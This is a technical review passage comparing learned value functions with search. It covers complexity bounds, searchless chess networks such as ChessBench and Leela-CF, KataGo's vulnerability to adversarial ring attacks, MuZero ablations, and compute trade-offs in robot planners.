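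For each action, the dynamics consist of at most three straight lines. The best policy, as a function of the state, has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, which is 2,048 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The optimal value function is a fractal with no slope at any point. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy earning at least 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces exponential in $H$. A standard ReLU network is piecewise linear, but with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width it cannot have that many pieces.

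This theorem needs no unproved assumption either, but it depends on how the network receives the state. If the binary digits arrive as separate inputs, the policy needs only one of them. Zhu and colleagues criticize counting linear pieces on similar grounds, saying the measure does not apply to functions in general. A network with about $H$ layers could also represent the values by imitating one Bellman backup after another, but Dong and colleagues found such networks hard to train even on a toy task.

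Lookahead makes the function easier to represent. If the agent searches $k$ steps ahead before using its learned values, the decisive digit moves $k$ places closer to the front, and the function needs only $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces. A plain search must compare $2^k$ sequences of actions to do this.

### Lookahead in Dong and colleagues' experiments

To see how common complicated value functions are, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with a horizon of 10 and dynamics that had at most four linear pieces for each action. Only 8.6% had a best policy with more than 100 pieces. When they designed the dynamics to fluctuate more, 68.7% had a best policy with more than 1,000 pieces.

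Dong and colleagues tested a deep Q-network on one of the fluctuating tasks, whose best policy has 765 pieces and whose optimal action values have about 40,000. With 16,384 hidden units, the network did not come close to the best reward after a million episodes. Adding three steps of lookahead with a learned model brought it near the optimum. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's limited capacity. But a network that wide can have over 16,000 pieces, enough to represent some set of action values that would produce the 765-piece policy. It is trained to match the optimal action values, which have more pieces than that, so the failure may come from the training target as much as from the size of the network.

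In robot simulations, four steps of lookahead clearly improved a trained agent controlling a humanoid but did little in simpler environments. In several other tasks, including one where a robot hand turns a cube, lookahead helped the agent learn from less data but stopped helping once the agent had trained long enough. Dong and colleagues found no realistic environment whose optimal values a sufficiently large network could not represent.

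Feng and Zhong measured the gap by fitting networks of various sizes to the dynamics, rewards, policy and action values in four simulated robot tasks. The action values always had the largest relative error, followed by the policy. Zhu and colleagues also report larger errors for action values than for rules. Feng and Zhong used a trained agent in place of the optimal one, so their errors reflect that agent's behaviour and the states it visited. A larger error does not necessarily lead to worse choices, as the action gap shows.

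### What the proofs assume

The NP-completeness of the 3-SAT process is proved outright, but a limit on networks requires a further assumption:

| Task | Best policy | Optimal values | Assumption needed to rule out a polynomial-width network with a fixed number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping bits | simple | not in AC0 | such a network exists |
| 3-SAT | NP-complete | NP-complete | TC0 ≠ NP |
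| Evaluating a circuit | in AC0 | P-complete | TC0 ≠ P (for the values) |
| Shifting digits | $2^{H+1}$ pieces | fractal | none, if the state is one real number |

For 3-SAT and circuit evaluation, the networks also store each number with a precision of about $\log n$ bits.

Ruling out deeper networks takes a stronger assumption, that NP is not inside P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If a polynomial-size network of any depth could compute the 3-SAT values, NP would be inside P/poly. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not rule out such a network, because P/poly allows a separate circuit for each input length and sets no limit on the work of finding it, just as training a network could take any amount of time.

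P versus NP is itself open. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains a proof of an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP that Anthropic released in November 2026. The proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, and it does not imply a separation for Boolean circuits.

Until recently, researchers could make a stronger conditional claim about 3-SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for it needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ above zero. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives one of the algorithms, which also counts the solutions. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

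$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from a polynomial factor. This grows more slowly than any $2^{cn}$ but faster than any polynomial.

Feng and Zhong's separations still hold, because none of them assumes the hypothesis. But the argument that a value function for the 3-SAT process must be exponentially large no longer works. A circuit can imitate an algorithm step by step without being much larger than the algorithm's running time, so circuits of subexponential size exist for these values. They are of no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The speed-up does not extend to all of NP. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take about $2^n$ steps, and Feng and Zhong's construction also covers that problem.

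### What search can and cannot add

Search with little compute also fails on the 3-SAT process. All the reward comes at the end, so a lookahead that stops early depends on the same value estimates that the network could not get right. A formula with 50 variables has about $10^{15}$ possible assignments, and a search that tries a million covers roughly a billionth of them.

But a search can keep going until it has tried every setting of the variables. With 30 variables there are about a billion settings, and an ordinary computer can try them all because the simple rules make each check quick. A single pass through a fixed network takes the same amount of computation for an easy formula as for a hard one. A larger network would do more, but its designer has to choose the size in advance, and every decision then uses the extra computation.

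An agent can use extra time before acting to compute step by step, without comparing plans. Feng and Zhong extend their limits to transformers, the networks behind language models, because a single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers also stays within TC0. But a transformer that writes down intermediate results and reads them back can take more steps on larger problems. In the circuit task, it could write down each gate's output in order, which takes $n$ easy steps and no search. For 3-SAT, a polynomial number of such steps would not be enough for every formula unless NP is inside P/poly, because the total computation is still polynomial.

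These results apply to the worst formulas of each size. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. These tools search, but they also exploit regularities that the worst cases lack. A learned value function might exploit some of the same regularities. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new 3-SAT algorithm will never beat the standard practical solvers.

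Perfect play in chess on an $n \times n$ board, with correspondingly many pieces, takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions. The theorem limits any single program that must handle every board size. It leaves open whether each size has a compact network that would take a great deal of computation to find, and it sets no limit for the ordinary board, where $n$ is always 8.

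## Chess and Go programs that play without search

Only experiments can show how far a network of practical size can replace search on an ordinary chessboard. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict how a searching program would evaluate each move. The network then played the move with the highest predicted value.

The ChessBench data set starts from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, spent 50 milliseconds searching each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion of these estimates, called action values, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute.

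The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters. It takes a position and a move and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal bands of winning chance. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, averages the bands, weighted by probability, into one action value, and plays the move with the highest value. It never generates the position that a move leads to. Memorization cannot explain its play, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

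In fast games on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. Bots play on in lost positions where humans tend to resign. Humans and bots seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more severely than humans do.

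Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs. To fix the scale, they set the network's rating to 2299, its rating against bots. The version of Stockfish that had labelled the data rated 2711, which is 412 points higher. With that gap, the network's expected score against Stockfish is about 8.5%, counting a draw as half a win.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, nearly matching the 95.6% solved by AlphaZero with 400 simulations of tree search per move. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. In the tournament, however, AlphaZero finished 171 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to an expected score of 27% for the network against it. A game gives a player dozens of chances to make a losing mistake, far more than a puzzle of a few moves.

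Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that a deep Q-network would probably need internal search to play chess well. The ChessBench network learned from labels instead of rewards, but like a deep Q-network, it plays the move with the highest predicted value. Its rating doesn't show whether it searches internally.

### What the network learned to predict

Ruoss and colleagues used smaller networks, with 9 million parameters, to compare three training targets. One network learned action values. Another learned state values and played by trying each legal move and choosing the one that left the opponent in the worst position. A third learned to imitate Stockfish's best move.

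| Training target | Puzzles solved, same games | Elo above imitation, same games | Elo above imitation, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move (imitation) | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Predicting action values worked better than predicting state values because it provided more training data. Each position supplies one state value but about 30 action values. With equal numbers of examples, the two methods performed equally well. The action-value network has to learn what each move does to the board, while the state-value program uses the rules of chess to look one step ahead, but this difference did not measurably weaken the action-value network's play. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that imitation did worse because its labels record only the best move, not how good the others were.

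The small action-value network chose the same move as Stockfish in only 63% of ordinary positions. It could still play well because the second-best move in many chess positions is almost as good as the best.

The share of puzzles solved also depended on the network's depth. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed, reasoning that each layer might carry out one step of an iterative computation such as search. The network with 2 layers solved 55% of puzzles, and the one with 4 layers solved 41%. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 80%, 81% and 80%. The result is equally consistent with learned search and with any other computation that needs several steps in a row.

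Letting Stockfish search for half a second per move instead of a twentieth of a second when producing the labels did not help the small networks, which still solved about 84% of the puzzles. Larger networks played better, but with diminishing gains. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo, and going from 136 to 270 million added 40. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether still larger networks would catch up with Stockfish.

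### Switching the search off

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero allow a more direct test, because the same network can play with or without its tree search. Without the tree search, the program can play the move that the policy output rates highest, which takes one run of the network. It can also choose by value, evaluating the position after each legal move and playing the move that leaves the opponent in the worst position. Chess researchers usually call both methods searchless, but choosing by value is one-step lookahead with a perfect model.

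Playing without search isn't always faster than tree search. On Ruoss and colleagues' hardware, Leela took 117 milliseconds to choose a move by value without search and 116 milliseconds to run a search of 400 simulations. The version without search was this slow because it evaluated the moves one after another.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report stronger searchless play in *Chessformer*. Their 191-million-parameter network, Leela-CF, treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input and learns which squares matter to each other in a given position, such as those a rook's move apart. It learned from games in which Leela played itself with search, so it too imitates a searching program. In a tournament that fixed the ChessBench network's rating at 2299, Leela-CF rated 2374 when it chose moves by policy and 2466 when it chose them by value. Choosing by policy took about 1/56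 of the ChessBench program's computation per move.

Monroe and colleagues also put Leela-CF inside the full Leela engine and played that engine against a version with Leela-CNN, an older convolutional network of about the same size. The engine with Leela-CF was 105 to 112 Elo stronger, depending on the time limit. Leela engines with networks of Leela-CF's design also won several online tournaments in which Stockfish competed.

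These figures measure what a better network adds to an engine that searches. They do not measure what search adds to Leela-CF, because Monroe and colleagues did not play Leela-CF with search against Leela-CF without it. But they show that search makes up for part of a network's weakness. Without search, Leela-CF led Leela-CNN by 278 points on policy and 298 on value. With search, the lead shrank to about 110. Draws may account for some of this, since they made up about half of the games between the two engines and tend to compress rating gaps.

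Ratings from separate tournaments may not be comparable. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged agents could shift considerably when other agents joined or left the pool. The two chess tournaments here agree well, however. The 9-million- and 136-million-parameter ChessBench networks played in both, and their ratings differed between the two by 19 and 2 points, respectively.

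### Raw networks in Go

The best-documented case in Go is KataGo, an open-source program built on the AlphaZero design. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated the strength of KataGo's best network of 2022 on a rating scale for human professionals. Without search, the network rated about 2738, the level of a weak professional. It rated about 3063 with 8 playouts per move and about 4500 with 512, compared with 3845 for the best human player.

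The estimates come from a chain of matches between programs, ending with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This method assumes that the rating gaps between programs can be added together. A separate check gave a similar result for the raw network. On a public Go server, bots that ran a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked among the top 100 European players.

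Newer networks need less search to pass the best humans. Wang and colleagues put the threshold at about 128 playouts per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 64 visits, a nearly equivalent measure, for a KataGo network from the end of 2023.

Wang and colleagues quote a rating of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's raw network, playing without search. AlphaGo Zero was DeepMind's first Go program to learn entirely from self-play. Its raw rating is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and beat a professional. With search, a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days reached about 4,500, though the 3,055 rating may belong to a different version.

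| Network | Policy alone | Choosing by value | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela, in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | – | 2299 (action values) | – |
| Leela-CNN | 2096 | 2168 | – |
| Leela-CF | 2374 | 2466 | – |
| KataGo (Go) | about 2738 | – | about 4500 (512 playouts) |
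| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3055 | – | about 4500 (three-day version) |

The chess and Go ratings are on different scales, and so are the two Go rows.

One step of lookahead adds between 72 and 215 Elo points to the chess networks. For AlphaZero and Leela, 400 simulations add a further 478 and 440 points, so the expected score of a program that chooses moves by value after one step of lookahead is only 6% or 7% against the same network with search. In Go, the gap is about 1,760 points, so the raw network would win roughly one game in 25,000. Part of the difference may be because Go games rarely end in draws and are longer than chess games, which gives small advantages on each move more time to add up.

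Better networks replace a fixed amount of search. Leela-CF choosing moves by value is level with AlphaZero running 400 simulations. But search also improves the better networks. Tree search improved on choosing by value almost as much for Leela as for AlphaZero, although Leela's network was over 400 points stronger.

More search keeps improving play beyond a few hundred visits per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports tests of one fixed chess network with different amounts of search. The network's score against the same opponent rose from 32% at 200 visits per move to 75% at 1,600, and each doubling of the search added about 81 Elo. At 600 visits, the program picked the same move as its 10,000-visit search in only 72% of positions.

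### Repetition and aimless play

Some of the ChessBench program's failures come mostly from the lack of earlier positions in its input, rather than from the lack of lookahead. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, so two situations with the same current board can have different true values. The network receives the same input for both. In the terms of the first section, its input is not Markov, and more training on that input cannot fix the problem. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that sets a move's value to 50% if it would complete a repetition, but the program still cannot avoid being forced into a repetition. Leela-CF's input includes the previous seven positions and markers for repeated ones.

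The program also plays aimlessly when it is winning easily. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Because it keeps no record of its plan, it could switch to another line on the next move. Ruoss and colleagues found that it sometimes drew or even lost such games.

This happens because ChessBench labels every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, even though Stockfish reports how many moves away the mate is. A mate in three and a mate in fifty are worth the same, so an agent can take a highest-valued move on every turn without ever winning. The proof that greedy choice is optimal on exact values does not rule this out, because it assumed a discount below 1 and winning chances have no discount. With a discount of 0.99 per move, a mate in three would be worth 97.0% and a mate in five 95.1%. The difference is more than two of the network's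 bands, so a greedy agent could tell the two mates apart without search.

Ruoss and colleagues instead had their program confirm its estimates with Stockfish when its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%. The program then played whichever of those moves Stockfish rated highest. Its play on Lichess therefore relied partly on search, but only when the game was nearly won.

### Missed tactics

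Strong human players who studied the program's games found that when it lost to a bot, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. In one such game, it captured a pawn with its bishop, and White then won the bishop by advancing another pawn.

In another game, the program strongly preferred to capture a knight with its rook and evaluated the position as better for Black, while Stockfish evaluated it as better for White. One move later, the program's evaluation matched Stockfish's. Exact values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they cannot change like this. Searching a move or two ahead could have given the program the better estimate before it chose its move.

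Leela's puzzle results isolate the effect of lookahead because the network is the same in each test. Leela solved 88.6% of the puzzles when it chose moves with its policy, 95.9% when it chose them with its value estimates, and 99.6% when it searched with 400 simulations.

The length of the required sequence also matters. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested BT4, one of Leela's transformer networks, on puzzles with a forced checkmate, using only the network's policy to choose moves. They used 20,000 puzzles of each length up to four moves and 5,000 that were five moves long.

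| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |
| Rough accuracy on the first move | 99.6% | 97% | 92% | 87% | 91% |

If a puzzle counts as solved only when every move is right, longer mates score lower partly because they have more moves to get right. The second row adjusts for this by dividing each score by the one before it. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after the right first move, so the result is a rough accuracy for the first move alone, assuming the shorter mate is of average difficulty for its length. On this estimate, the first move is clearly harder to find in a long mate than in a short one, but accuracy does not keep falling with every extra move.

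BT4 can miss even a mate in one move. In a position that Lin and colleagues examined, it gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed one of White's own pawns that seemed irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Any program that checked each legal move for mate would have found the mating move.

### Unusual positions

Chess960 is a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. A program that searches can still use its model of the rules to look ahead, but a network that plays without search must rely on what it learned from ordinary games. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network against bots fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960.

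Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested knowledge of the rules separately from quality of play. They removed positions from ChessBench that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens, then trained a 270-million-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's moves in the remaining positions. The network could choose illegal moves, and they counted how often it did.

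| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97% | 30% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights | 90% | 2% |

The network's knowledge of the rules transferred to new positions much better than its ability to choose good moves. Agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of move quality, because a starting position offers many reasonable moves. In the Chess960 starting positions, 89% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten.

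Whole games give a clearer comparison. Mészáros and colleagues played the network against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, which add noise to the search. The network finished between levels 2 and 3 in standard chess and between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all.

On Lichess, the same network had a rating of 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also lose the benefit of their memorized openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both. All of these results come from an imitation network, so they do not directly show how well a value function would perform.

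### Circular groups in Go

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo by exploiting its mistakes, though the program loses to human amateurs. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's value network predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and this confidence often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

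More search reduces the failure only slowly. KataGo's developer began adding circular positions to its training in December 2022, and researchers then trained new attackers against the improved networks:

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no search | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, with circular positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
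| May 2023, with circular positions in training | 100,000 | 18% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |

Wang and colleagues ran the tests up to May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues ran the later ones. For the first two networks, each result at 100,000 visits and above comes from 40 or 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

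Another of Wang and colleagues' attacks tricked KataGo's raw network into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Search easily repairs this kind of mistake. The attacker won 99.9% of games against the raw network, but KataGo lost only 15% of games with 8 visits per move, and the attack no longer worked with 32 or more. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that placed stones at random, but 4 visits made it much harder to exploit.

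The difference is probably how many moves ahead the search must look to find the evidence. Passing ends the game almost at once, so even a tiny tree contains the final score. The capture of a ring can be many moves away, and until the tree reaches it, the search relies on the same value network that misjudges the ring. Values in Go are not discounted, so if the network makes the same error at every position at the edge of the tree, the search carries that error back in full.

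Training has not removed the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds, and the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, and circular attacks beat that too. Amateurs easily learn to defend against these attacks, so the missing knowledge is not especially complicated. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program plays only opponents with the same blind spots.

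### How far the results carry beyond board games

Chess and Go suit search because the program knows the rules exactly and both players see the whole board. With exact rules, the model errors in Sikchi and colleagues' bound are zero. In poker, a search must also consider what each player knows, and a robot can predict the effects of its own movements only imperfectly. The large gains from 400 simulations may therefore overstate what search would add in poker or robotics.

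Chess and Go also suit learned values because the goal never changes and a computer can generate unlimited practice games. The ChessBench network was trained on labels from Stockfish, whose search and evaluation had already estimated the distant consequences of each move. The network therefore did not use bootstrapping, or training on its own value estimates. Its success shows that a network can store good values for a game that lasts dozens of moves, but not that an agent could have learned them from wins and losses alone.

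## Experiments that move search between training and play

Stockfish did all the searching behind ChessBench before training began. Programs like AlphaZero and MuZero instead search throughout training, guided by the network being trained. Researchers can therefore switch off search in one part of the process at a time and measure how much worse the program plays.

The training method is called expert iteration. In MuZero, one round goes like this:

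1. The network outputs a policy and a value for the current state.
2. A tree search guided by both divides its visits among the possible actions. The share of visits each action receives forms a second policy, usually better than the first.
3. The program picks its action from the second policy and saves the state, the visit shares and the reward.
4. Training moves the network's policy towards the visit shares. It also moves the network's value towards the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's estimate of everything after them, which is a form of bootstrapping.
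5. The updated network guides the next search.

Suppose the policy network gives a strong sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search examines the moves that follow and gives the sacrifice 60% of its visits. After enough training, the network gives the sacrifice a high probability before any search, so later searches can concentrate on the moves after it. If the network could store the results of a full search $h$ steps deep without error, each round of search and training would be equivalent to $h$ sweeps of value iteration. Ten rounds at depth five would then produce values that account for 50 steps, although no single search went beyond five.

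### Removing search from MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues trained several versions of MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and control of three simulated bodies. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for full MuZero.

| Version | Search sets the training targets | Search picks actions in training | Search picks actions in the final test | Median score |
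|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | no | no | no | 46.7% |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| Data | no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| Learn + Data | yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Versions that compute training targets without search still use the learned model to look one step ahead, which is similar to having action values. Search during training accounts for about four fifths of the improvement from the one-step version to full MuZero. It produces better targets, and it also makes the program act better, so the program visits more useful states. The better targets mattered more in Sokoban, Go and the running task Cheetah, while the other five tasks gained more from the more useful states.

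In the final test, search helped strongly only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-jointed pendulum. Even in Sokoban, which seems to demand planning, a network trained with search did nearly as well without it. But MuZero ran only 10 to 150 simulations per move in these experiments, so they do not show how much thousands of simulations would add.

Training with search trees only two steps deep still produced reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go, as one would expect if the network carries results from one round to the next. The number of simulations mattered more than the depth, but too many simulations made the results worse in many of the tasks.

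More search at play time did not reliably help either. On the seven tasks other than Go, using 625 simulations per move lowered scores by a median of 4.7 percentage points compared with the usual budget, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. When the real simulator replaced the learned model, the extra search raised scores by about 2 points.

The values were a larger problem. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action instead of favouring those the policy suggests. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying every first action and choosing the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the values were least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes, so an agent that picks the highest value often picks an action whose value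 is overestimated. This problem does not arise everywhere. AlphaZero's chess network also learned from its own games, but it played better when choosing moves by value than by policy.

### Trading training for search in Hex

MuZero's results show where search helps, but not how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. Jones (2021) measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards of different sizes and saved copies during training. The copies from the 9×9 board then played using search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

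For a fixed playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed at play time by a factor of about fifteen. This held down to a search tree of one node, where the program relies on the network's output for the current position. By this rule, a network of fixed size would need roughly 200 times more training to play as well with one node as it did with 512.

Jones had expected play-time compute to be much cheaper, and offers an explanation for why it is not a simple bargain either way: a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. Which is cheaper overall depends on how often the program will play. Let $C$ be the training compute, $T$ the compute per move needed for a given strength, and $M$ the number of moves the program will ever make. Jones's exchange rate means that $T$ is proportional to $C^{-1.18}$.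 The total, $C + MT$, is then smallest when

$$C = 1.18\,MT$$

so the cheapest program spends slightly more on training than on all its later moves together. If it will make ten times as many moves, it is worth training about 2.9 times as long. The formula stops applying once the search is down to one node, because there is no more search to remove.

Nine-by-nine Hex is small enough for Jones's best networks to match a program that plays perfectly, so the exchange rate may not hold in harder games. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied four other board games but kept the search at 300 simulations per move in both training and play, so their work doesn't test the exchange rate. They did find that in checkers and Oware, strength rose with network size and then fell. The larger networks were more accurate about common but unimportant endgame positions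 and less accurate about early positions.

Neumann and Gros also found that, in Connect Four, the networks' values were most accurate in the positions that occurred most often. These positions also took a conventional solver longest, because they have so many possible continuations. Learned values can therefore be most reliable where search takes longest, while a solver can quickly search the rarer positions near the end of a game.

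### The break-even point

Replacing search saves computation only if the agent makes enough decisions to repay the training. The break-even number is

$$N = \frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{cost per decision with search} - \text{cost per decision without it}}$$

This comparison is fair only if both methods act about equally well.

Ruoss and colleagues estimate that labelling ChessBench took about 8,864 days of single-threaded Stockfish time, or 1.5 seconds for a typical position. Even if training and running the network took no compute, it would have to choose about 510 million moves to save that much time, one for each position Stockfish labelled. That is nearly 13 million games at 40 moves each. Whenever a search uses as much compute to label each training example as it would to make a decision in play, the network must make at least as many decisions as it had examples before it saves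 any compute. ChessBench was built to test whether a network could replace search, so its labelling time is a poor guide to how much compute a practical system would need.

The robot controller in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) made up for the computation used in its training much sooner. It builds on LeWorldModel, a network that turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers and predicts how an action will change them. The usual way to control a robot with LeWorldModel is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples 300 action sequences, predicts where each one leads, shifts its sampling towards the best 30, and repeats this 30 times. Each plan therefore takes 9,000 simulated rollouts and 45,000 calls to the predictor.

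Nguyen and colleagues replaced all of this with a small network called GC-IDM, which takes the current state, the goal and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. They trained it on pairs of moments from recorded demonstrations, up to 50 steps apart. The later moment served as the goal, and the network learned to predict the action taken at the earlier one. Training took about 20 minutes on one GPU for each task.

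In Two-Room, where the agent must pass through a doorway, an episode of 50 steps took 10.502 seconds of computing time with CEM and 0.276 seconds with GC-IDM. The saving is about 0.2 seconds per decision, so

$$N \approx \frac{1200\text{ s}}{0.2045\text{ s}} \approx 5{,}900 \text{ decisions}$$

or 117 episodes. The same calculation gives 110 to 115 episodes for the other three tasks, assuming that training and testing used comparable hardware. Planning itself became 100 to 130 times faster, but whole episodes of a cube-moving task became only 2.2 times faster because most of the remaining time went on other work, such as simulating the physics and drawing the images.

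GC-IDM also succeeded more often than CEM in three of the four tasks and about equally often in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. With more computation, CEM reached 90% in Push-T, against 84% for GC-IDM. As the distance to the goal increased from 5 steps to 50, GC-IDM's success rate fell from 94% to 70% in Push-T but stayed at 93% or more in the other tasks.

The 20 minutes doesn't include the work of the expert demonstrators, who had already solved the problem of how to act. GC-IDM learned from their actions, not from CEM's plans. CEM depends on the same recordings, but only to learn how the world responds to actions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the world model's orderly internal representation already holds much of what a planner would find. That may be true, but they did not compare it with a less orderly representation, and good demonstrations could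 explain much of the result.

### A planner that learns to revise

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) still uses the world model during play, but makes 20 predictions per plan where CEM makes 45,000. It drafts a plan of five blocks of five actions, predicts where the plan leads, and revises it three times. In training, the network learns to make plans whose predicted result is close to the goal, rather than to copy the demonstrators' actions. The demonstrations still supply the goals and show which actions are realistic.

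| Controller | Predictions per plan | Training beyond the world model | Success in Push-T | Success in the cube task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 45,000 | none | 82.5% | 67% |
| GC-IDM | 0 | about 20 minutes | 84.2% | 98.7% |
| LePlanner | 20 | about 89 minutes | 94.5% | 76–92% |

The first two rows come from Nguyen and colleagues' tests and the third from Bansal and colleagues', which used different episodes. The table gives LePlanner's mean result for Push-T. Its headline result of 98% was the best pair of results from eleven sets of 50 episodes. Bansal and colleagues found that LePlanner was 3 to 49 times faster per episode than CEM. If CEM takes about ten seconds per episode, as in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, LePlanner must run more than 500 episodes to save as much time as its training took.

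LePlanner lies between search and a plain policy because it improves one plan using the plan's predicted consequences, without comparing thousands of plans. The first revision helps most. Predicted results improved through the fifth revision and then got worse, so LePlanner does not keep benefiting from more time as an ordinary search does.

An early version of LePlanner also did worse when it planned more often. It succeeded in 88% of Push-T episodes when it carried out each whole plan before making another, but in only 52% when it planned again after every block. Its training had scored only the distance to the goal at the end of the plan, so arriving at once scored the same as arriving five blocks later, and each new plan could delay arrival again. The ChessBench program delayed checkmate for the same reason. Scoring each plan at the time when the goal should be reached fixed the problem.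 CEM also scores only the end of its plans, which may be why its success rate fell from 90% to 34% when it planned more often.

### When a little search is worth the time

Removing search makes less sense when decisions are rare and mistakes are permanent. In *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces*, Tao and Wang (2026) simulated a vehicle that drives around recharging 250 wireless sensors. A sensor that runs out of energy is lost for good. The vehicle starts with about 1,125 possible stops, and a learned policy picks up to 32 of them for a tree search to examine. The search uses the simulator's exact rules and a learned value function.

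Tao and Wang varied the number of simulated steps per decision and measured how many sensors survived in ten test scenarios:

| Simulated steps per decision | Sensors surviving | Share of steps beyond the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (policy alone) | 43.2% | – |
| 32 | 43.3% | 21% |
| 64 | 43.7% | 56% |
| 128 | 44.5% | 78% |
| 512 | 44.6% | 94% |
| 2,048 | 44.6% | 99% |

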